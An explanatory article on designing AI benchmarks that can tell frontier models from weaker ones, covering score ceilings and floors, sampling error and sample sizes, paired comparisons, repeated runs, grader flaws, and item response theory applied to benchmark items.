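# Designing benchmarks that tell frontier AI models from weaker ones

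## What it means for a benchmark to tell AI models apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The tasks, also called items, may be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, companies look at them when choosing one, and researchers use them to track progress over the years. All of these uses require a more capable model to score reliably higher than a less capable one. A benchmark can meet this requirement for one set of models but not for another, and it tends to stop meeting it as models improve. Most benchmarks stop meeting it within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

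### From item to score

GPQA Diamond is a simple example of a benchmark, with 198 graduate-level science questions that have four options each. The testing software inserts each question and its options into a prompt template, which typically includes instructions to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. A grader, here a short pattern-matching script, finds the letter in the model's response and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, evaluators repeat the whole test, usually 8 to 32 times, and average the results, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. Epoch AI also tried several templates and randomness settings on one OpenAI model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a range no wider than it got from repeated runs of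 a single set-up.

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are more complex. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a software project and a report of a problem in it, then edits the code. The grader runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check the database for the reservation. When no script can judge the result, a second model or, at greater cost, human experts grade it against a written rubric.

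The harness is the software, prompts, tools and budget with which a model runs on a benchmark, and it matters a good deal for agents. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The machines that run the benchmark can also affect scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so a difference between two models' scores means little if their harnesses also differed.

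### Floor, ceiling and the range between them

Suppose that three models of plainly different ability take three tests, each with 400 four-option questions. The scores below are invented.

| | Too easy | Too hard | Well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (frontier) | 96% | 26% | 71% |
| Model B (a generation behind) | 97% | 24% | 52% |
| Model C (small and old) | 95% | 27% | 34% |
| Headroom above the best score | 3 points | 73 points | 29 points |

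With 400 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is about one point on the easy test and a little over two on the others. So B's lead over A on the easy test is luck, because all three models have reached the ceiling. On the hard test all three are guessing, which yields 25% on average, and C comes first by chance. Only the well-placed test puts the models in their true order, by margins that chance would almost never produce. The hard test has by far the most headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one, but it fails to separate the models, so a low top score is poor evidence that a new benchmark will separate models.

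Both failures occur in practice. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the 57-subject MMLU exam, reports scores for four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the score expected from guessing, and only the 175-billion-parameter model did clearly better, at 43.9%. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the ceiling problem. It compares the official release of a Qwen model, whose parameters anyone can download, with a copy that Chen and colleagues trained further on materials science. The two scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials exam, which had hardly any room left to show a gap. On FrontierMat's 330 problems from current research, they scored 36.7% and 55.4%. That 18.7-point gap may overstate the second model's advantage, because Chen and colleagues had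 used FrontierMat to guide the extra training.

The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark may be below 100%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest model cannot score much above 93%.

Between floor and ceiling the loss of resolution is gradual. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the model's capability:

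$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises from 0 to 1. Where the curve is flat, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in score. For example, Ihle and Bynke calculate in *A benchmark is a sensor* that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath determines a model's capability to within about 0.75 units on Epoch AI's capability scale, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. They warn that their assumption of constant noise fits badly near the ends of the curve, so the ratio between these margins is rough.

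METR, an evaluation group, ran into the same problem in early 2026 with a different scale. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can solve, measured in the time human programmers need. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR could only estimate its rating as between 5 and 66 hours, Lee reports.

### Separating tiers and ordering near-equals

People want benchmarks to separate tiers of models, for instance to show that frontier models are ahead of the previous generation. They also want benchmarks to rank models that are nearly equal, for instance to identify the best of several frontier models. A leaderboard, which ranks models by score, appears to do both.

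In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined how well the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard told its entries apart, using a February 2026 snapshot with 173 entries. They drew thousands of random samples from the benchmark's 500 tasks, ranked all the entries on each sample, and recorded the range of ranks that each entry occupied. They put entries whose ranges shared a common rank into the same tier. This produced 15 tiers, so the benchmark sorted the field quite finely, but it could not identify a single best entry. Thirteen entries shared the top tier, and the two tied leaders, at 79.2%, ranked first in about 30% and 29% of the samples, compared with 26% for the third-ranked entry.

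The leading tier has thirteen members because Xu and colleagues used ranges that cover 80% of the samples. With ranges that cover 99%, it grows to 29. Both leaders ran the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different harnesses, so the leaderboard was partly failing to rank harnesses rather than models.

Newer models show the same pattern on FrontierMat. GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7%, clearly ahead of the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%), but Chen and colleagues could not reliably tell it apart from another GPT-6 model, GPT-6-Sol (51.4%).

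Adding subjects to a benchmark does not always settle the order of the top models. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took pairs of models with published MMLU scores and checked three things about the one with the higher average: whether its lead was of meaningful size, whether it won in most subjects, and whether it stayed ahead after a few subjects were removed. Failures were most common among the ten best models and became rarer as the comparison widened to the top sixty. They were about as common with 7 subjects as with all 57, which Oh attributes to real differences in which subjects each model is better at. In such a case, there may be no single best model for a larger test to identify.

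*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation may come from noise, flawed items or a weakness that all current models share, and a new type of model can restore the separation. Neither definition requires models to reach human level, since they can pass it and still differ measurably. The two states are hard to distinguish in practice because few benchmarks have a known ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in.

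A saturated benchmark still has some uses. Anthropic recommends continuously running tests with pass rates near 100%, because a drop signals that something has broken.

### Ng's test of a good evaluation

In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025), Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, proposed a criterion for a successful evaluation. When a skilled human judge finds system A significantly better than system B, A should score significantly higher, and when the two perform alike, their scores should be close. If any pair of systems violates this, the evaluation contains an error, and its builders should adjust it until the pair's scores satisfy both conditions. Ng also suggests removing examples that are too easy or too hard to distinguish one version from another.

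The advice is for teams that are improving a single product, perhaps starting with five examples, and can look at the outputs themselves. It assumes there is already a trustworthy judgment of which system is better, but for closely matched frontier models doing expert work, the benchmark may have to provide that judgment. The advice also doesn't say how large a difference must be to count as "significant", a threshold that depends on the number of items. An evaluation that has correctly ranked every pair tried so far may also fail on next year's models.

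The criterion also does not cover why one system scores higher. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data, lets a model repeat an answer it could not have worked out. A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability being tested, such as picking the longest option on a test where the correct answers tend to be longer. Either can create a score gap between equally capable models, or leave models in the order the judge expects while making the size of the gaps meaningless.

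*Benchmark^2* (2026) measures part of this idea with a "discriminability score". The score is the spread of the models' results (their standard deviation divided by their mean) multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two points apart. Calculating it requires no judge, but a spread caused by contamination raises the score as much as a real one. The two-point threshold is also the same whatever the length of the test, so on a benchmark of 40 questions, where each answer is worth 2.5 points, a single answer is enough to separate two models.

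### Successive generations of benchmarks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a suite of nine language-understanding tasks. The best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated that non-expert humans would score 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) Introduced a harder successor because GLUE had limited room left for improvement. MMLU followed in 2020 and shifted the emphasis to academic and professional knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU scores, although they still appear in results for less advanced Indian models, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). GPQA (late 2023) and Humanity's Last Exam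 (early 2025) then used harder questions written by subject experts, while other benchmarks tested models on agent tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, one of these agent benchmarks, rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, according to results from developers' and independent runs compiled in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026). Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE was useful for about two years and MMLU for roughly four, and expects SWE-bench Verified to be useful for about two. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was describing as obsolete the benchmarks built from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It advised designers to give up at least one of those features.

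### Kinds of evidence

Part of what keeps a benchmark useful can be worked out mathematically. Statistics and test theory show how many items a comparison needs and how hard they should be, but the results are only as good as their assumptions, such as that items are independent of one another. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature of a test or of a model's training and hold the rest fixed, can establish causes, though often on smaller or older models than the ones people want to compare. Leaderboard records cover many more benchmarks but lack that control. Among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, age was associated with saturation and also differed between several of the groups they wanted to compare. Validity studies test whether a score reflects the ability the benchmark is named for. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example,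 examines 56 benchmarks to see whether those that supposedly measure the same thing rank models similarly. The history of a single benchmark can show in detail how it gained or lost the ability to tell models apart, but other benchmarks may not follow the same course. Records of adoption show which benchmarks developers and evaluation organisations use, but that choice also reflects cost, habit and how well a developer's own model scores.

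## Statistics: how many questions a comparison needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, because the benchmark's items are a sample of those its builders could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024) applied standard sampling statistics to language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and much of the later work extends that article. Once designers decide how small a gap between models they want to detect, they can use the same statistics to calculate how many items a new benchmark needs.

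### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn item right. Each item then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and its square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets half the items right, the standard error is 5 points on a test of 100 items and 2.5 points on a test of 400. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many items. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 100 items is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

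If models A and B take separately drawn sets of *n* items, their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

With 100 items each and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

### From a gap to a number of items

Two error rates determine how many items are enough. At 95% confidence, evaluators declare a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms between equal models to 5%. At 80% power, a real gap of the chosen size passes that threshold four times in five, which requires the true gap to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The gap δ must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

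$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Two models that score 60% and 30% have variances of 0.24 and 0.21 and a squared gap of 0.09, so comparing them takes about 40 items. For two models near 50% that are 3 points apart, the variances sum to 0.50 and the squared gap is only 0.0009, so the comparison takes about 4,400 items. Nearly all of that increase comes from the gap, which is ten times smaller and so requires a hundred times as many items. A few dozen good items can therefore separate models a generation apart, but ranking frontier models that are 3 points apart takes thousands. The normal approximation behind the formula is rough for only a few dozen items, so a cautious designer would add some.

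Chance error is smaller when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, but the gaps between models shrink faster there, so using very easy or very hard questions doesn't reduce the number a comparison needs.

### Comparing models item by item

Models usually take the same test, and they tend to find the same items hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the two models on each item. The difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. If the models disagree on a share *d* of the items, the variance of the difference is *d* − δ², and

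$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If two models each succeed about half the time, independently, they disagree on half the items, and the formula again gives 4,400 items. If they disagree on only a fifth of the items, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,700 items. The table shows how many items are needed for other gaps between models that score near 50%.

| True gap | Items needed if results are independent | Items needed if compared item by item, with disagreement on a fifth |
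|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 620 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 16,000 |

For items marked right or wrong, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and tests whether either model is right on more of them than chance would explain.

In practice, pairing reduces the number of questions a little less than in this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*). Near 50% accuracy, this means the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing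 cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39) over 40 comparisons from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula in that comparison to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired. Miller's worked example requires only 969 questions for a 3-point gap because it assumes that each question yields a probability of success, with no randomness between answers.

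Standard software makes it easy to get this calculation wrong. Kotawala considered two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The correct answer is 1,028 items, but three of five common formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user applies the textbook correction for pairing to their per-model output.

Even large benchmarks can't reliably separate some pairs of models. Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard comparisons had too few questions for 95% confidence and 80% power, as did 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. A benchmark of that size could easily have missed a gap as small as the one observed, so the result does not show that the two models are equal.

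### Repeated runs

The formulas so far treat a model's result on an item as a single draw. Wang splits the total variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same item. Averaging *K* answers per item divides the prediction noise by *K* and leaves the data noise unchanged. In Miller's example, where item difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. For a paired comparison on 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

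The gain is often larger with real models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must typically be 11 points apart to differ significantly in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Agents are especially variable, because a small early difference can send two attempts in different directions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of attempts at the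 same task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One attempt then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. They calculate that, with this spread, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks tested and leave out data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat their own answers to 100 true-or-false questions on every run, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every repeat run will show the same 2-point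 gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as a substitute for averaging repeated answers. A model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time may then answer it correctly every time, which turns prediction noise that averaging could have removed into data noise that averaging can't remove. The setting can also change the ability being tested. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, and results still varied between runs.

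Repeating agent runs is expensive, and many agent benchmarks are also short. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks. Once several models solve some of the tasks, comparisons between them are subject to ordinary sampling error. Wang considers a possible defence of such small sets, which is that even one success on a very hard problem is informative because nobody can guess the answer. This is true of a famous open problem, but if success is that unlikely, most evaluations will yield no successes and no information.

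### Items that share a source

The standard error formula also assumes that items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and translated tests repeat one question in several languages, so a model that fails one item in such a cluster is more likely to fail the others. Miller corrects for this by multiplying the deviations from the mean for every pair of items in the same cluster and adding these products to the variance. The products cancel out on average when results within a cluster are unrelated, and they make the whole cluster count as one item when the results are identical.

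The correction can be large. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that it raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. A factor of three makes a benchmark only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

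The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores of 134 submissions with equal weight for each project, and some scores changed by as much as 12 points. One of the two leaders fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, with a 95% interval from 69.0% to 83.3%. This interval is about twice as wide as the simple formula gives for 500 independent tasks, partly because a project with few tasks now counts as much as one with many. A designer who wants scores to hold for software in general gains more from adding projects than from adding tasks from the same 12.

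### Prompts and graders

Bjarnason and colleagues review earlier studies showing that changes in spacing, punctuation or the order of examples can shift scores substantially. However, the templates that Epoch AI tried on one OpenAI model made little difference. Wang counts the prompt as another source of prediction noise, which suggests averaging over several wordings as well as over runs. Using one wording for every model costs less to run, but that wording may happen to suit one of them.

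Grading errors are harder to average away. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty graders, such as one that rejects "4.00" when the key has "4". A model that writes numbers in the rejected format loses points on every such item, and a longer test with the same grader repeats the error.

On coding benchmarks, the grader may also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. Four of the top five agents changed rank. The average drop is several times larger than the sampling error on 500 tasks, so error bars around the original scores would not have revealed the problem. Stricter tests can also reject valid solutions, and the new tests for 53 tasks were overfitted and needed correction. A designer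 with a limited budget may therefore gain more from checking the grader than from writing additional items.

### Signal and noise in model development

Developers also use benchmarks to choose between ways of training a model. They train small models on, say, two different datasets, and use the better dataset for the large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, investigated which benchmarks make such choices reliable, using 30 benchmarks and 465 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score:

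$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), again divided by the mean. The paper uses this measure because it takes little compute and closely follows the variation between training runs with different starting values or data orders.

Their main experiment used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the two ranked in the same order for small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, as for models with 1 billion. They call the share of pairs that did "decision accuracy". It was only weakly related to signal or noise alone, but the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of its variation between benchmarks. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, had little signal or noise, while the science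 test ARC-Challenge had a lot of both.

Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of raising the ratio. The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. This change improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and decision accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Small models rarely solve such problems, but the better ones still assign a higher probability to the solution. This scoring requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed reference answer, so it suits a laboratory's internal development better than comparisons between other companies' frontier agents.

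Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also helped. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of the larger models with decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 subjects did. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. The third change, averaging the scores of several checkpoints, raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average over all 30 benchmarks, but its effects on single benchmarks were smaller and less consistent.

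More items are better when they are of similar quality. Items that are mislabelled or unrelated to the ability being tested add variance without adding to the gap between models, which may explain how the 16 subjects succeeded with fewer items.

Wang objects to measuring noise by the variation between training runs, because every run is tested on the same questions and the measure therefore misses data noise. Heineman and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, have little sampling error but vary a good deal between checkpoints. Each side is right for a different use, since someone choosing between two released models needs to know whether the gap would hold on a new set of questions, while someone choosing a training method also needs to know whether it would hold in another training run.

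### Measures of separability

Several groups have proposed a single number for how well a benchmark separates models. *AutoBencher* (2024), a method for generating benchmarks automatically, measures how far apart the models' accuracies are on a dataset. Heineman's signal and the discriminability score of *Benchmark^2* are also based on the spread of scores. None of the three adjusts for the number of items, so a gap that could be due to chance on a short test is not discounted. The spread also depends on which models are tested, and adding one very weak model increases Heineman's signal without making the top models easier to tell apart.

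*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, uses a measure that accounts for sampling error. It resamples the benchmark's results many times and records how consistently the same model wins in each pair. A benchmark scores better on this measure if it is longer or has a less noisy grader.

*The Measure of All Measures* (2025) has separate metrics for hardness, separability and diversity of content, and applies them to mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction-following and agent benchmarks. It also proposes a leaderboard index that gives more credit for hard items. This weighting concentrates the score on fewer items, which raises the score's standard error, so the index will separate models better only if their gaps on the hard items are large enough to compensate.

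### Neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that paired tests could not separate any two neighbouring entries among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified. They applied an exact version of McNemar's test to each of the 29 neighbouring pairs, using the task-by-task results that the leaderboard publishes for 134 submissions. The smallest *p*-value was 0.545, above the 0.05 threshold for significance. Li (2026) cites this finding in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*

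The typical pair disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks. One entry needed a lead of about 16 tasks, or 3 percentage points, to pass the test, but the typical lead was a single task. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so the finding applies to that leaderboard and not to the models of late 2026.

Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty entries, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, 435 comparisons between equal entries would produce about 22 false alarms. Liu and colleagues could sort the thirty entries into two or three tiers, depending on the correction. They also ran the neighbour test on the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and whose 24 submissions scored from 0.2% to 52.6%. There it separated 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, helped by the larger number of tasks and the wider gaps between scores.

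Part of the explanation is that the leading agents solve mostly the same tasks. All of the top ten solved 285 tasks and none solved 51, which left 164 that could distinguish any of the ten. Between two leading agents, the stronger typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker solved, whereas 77.4% would be expected if their successes were unrelated. This overlap alone does not prevent separation, because a lead of six tasks would have been significant if the stronger agent had solved everything the weaker one did. The agents are hard to separate because the tasks that only one of the two solved were split almost evenly between them.

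Dropping the tasks that every leading agent solves or fails widens the spread of scores but doesn't help separate neighbouring entries. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The spread rose from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but McNemar's test still separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The test already ignores tasks on which two entries agree, so removing them adds no information. A separability measure based on spread would have shown a large improvement.

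More runs might help, because each submission attempts each task only once, so some of the disagreements are prediction noise. We can't tell from the leaderboard how many. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness differed by a median of 27 tasks, but the harness may have changed between submission dates.

Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical untied pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. With tasks on which the two agents' disagreements split 60 to 40 in favour of one, about 900 would be enough. Both estimates place the expected gap exactly at the threshold of significance, where a test detects it only half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many tasks.

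## Test theory: how hard the questions should be

About two-thirds of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified could not help rank its top ten entries, because either all ten solved them or none did. Educational testers have long had the same problem with exam questions that are too easy or too hard for the candidates. Their main tool for it, item response theory, places the difficulty of a question and the ability of the person answering it on a single scale. Applied to AI models, the theory predicts which tasks can separate which models.

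### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In a common version of the theory, the probability *P* that a model solves an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. If *a* is large, models a little below *b* nearly always fail and models a little above it nearly always succeed. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts often define the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of ability to 1.

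A program estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties and discriminations from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item. It adjusts all these values together until the predicted probabilities fit the right and wrong answers as closely as possible. An item's estimated difficulty depends on how the models performed, so it can differ a good deal from what the item's writer expected.

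Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The models' chances of answering three items correctly are as follows.

| Item difficulty | Model at θ = 0 | Model at θ = 1 | Model at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

On items of difficulty 1, the gap between each model and the next is 32 points. On items of difficulty −1 or 4, the gap between the two stronger models is less than 4 points. By the unpaired formula in the previous section, separating those two models takes about 30 items of difficulty 1, but about 330 items at either of the other difficulties.

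### Item information

Item information measures how much a single answer helps to locate a model on the scale. A small rise in ability changes the probability of success by *aP*(1 − *P*), the slope of the curve, while the variance of a single answer is *P*(1 − *P*). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

An item gives the most information, *a*²/4, when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For a model at θ = 1, an item of difficulty 1 yields 0.56 units and an item of difficulty 4 yields 0.024, so the easier item gives about as much information as 23 of the harder ones. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

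Raising an item's discrimination gives more information about models near its difficulty but less about models far from it. Doubling *a* from 1.5 to 3 quadruples the information for models right at the item's difficulty. For models two units away, it cuts the information to about a fifth, because the steeper curve has flattened out there.

How hard the questions should be therefore depends on which models the benchmark is for. The table compares the standard errors of estimated ability for two 100-item tests whose items all have a discrimination of 1.5.

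| Ability of the model | All 100 items at difficulty 1 | 20 items each at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The concentrated test is better at ranking models close to ability 1, while the spread-out test is better at separating several tiers and stays precise for longer as models improve. For a model at ability 4, which is above the difficulty of every item in the spread-out test, that test's standard error is about half that of the concentrated test.

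Items far above every current model contribute almost nothing to either purpose. If no model has solved an item, the results can't determine its difficulty, since any sufficiently high value fits them. The item may become useful when a stronger model arrives, or it may turn out to have a wrong answer key. A new benchmark needs some items above the current frontier to stay useful as models improve, but they can't replace items that today's models solve about half the time.

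### Guessing and flawed items

Real items often depart from this curve at both ends. A weak model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a strong model can fail an ambiguous or wrongly keyed one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, use a version of the theory with two more parameters:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The guessing rate *c* is the success rate of very weak models, and the feasibility *d* is the success rate of very strong ones. If *a* is 1.5 and *c* is 25%, as with four options, guessing removes 40% of an item's information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. For a model two units below, it removes almost seven-eighths, because most of that model's correct answers are lucky guesses. A multiple-choice format therefore removes the largest share of information from the hard items that designers add to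 challenge the best models.

Zhou and colleagues fitted this curve to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were deliberately weak. One neural network estimated each model's ability, a second estimated each item's four parameters, and the formula combined these estimates into a prediction. The method correctly predicted 80% of held-out results, compared with 72% for a conventional fitting method.

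The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3's ability was well above 3.0. At the discrimination in the example above, a model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty solves that item 95% of the time. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since taken the same benchmarks.

The benchmarks with the steepest items were not the most informative, as the ranks of four of the eleven benchmarks show (1 is best or, for difficulty, hardest).

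| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Slope at the best model's ability | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| MATH | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had highly discriminating items, but they were below the level of all the strong models. GPQA Diamond had the least discriminating items of the eleven benchmarks, but they were hard enough to be informative about the best models.

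Zhou and colleagues then picked 1,000 items in different ways and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking from two chatbot arenas, where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For the strong models, τ was 0.24 with either all 41,871 items or 1,000 random ones, but 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which the full set ordered 13 pairs as the voters did and the selected set ordered 20.

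The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination could not rank the strong models, which all got the same score on them. When the weak models were included, scores on those items had about four times the variance of scores on the full set. A designer who judged separation by the spread of scores across a mixed group of models would therefore have chosen those 1,000 items.

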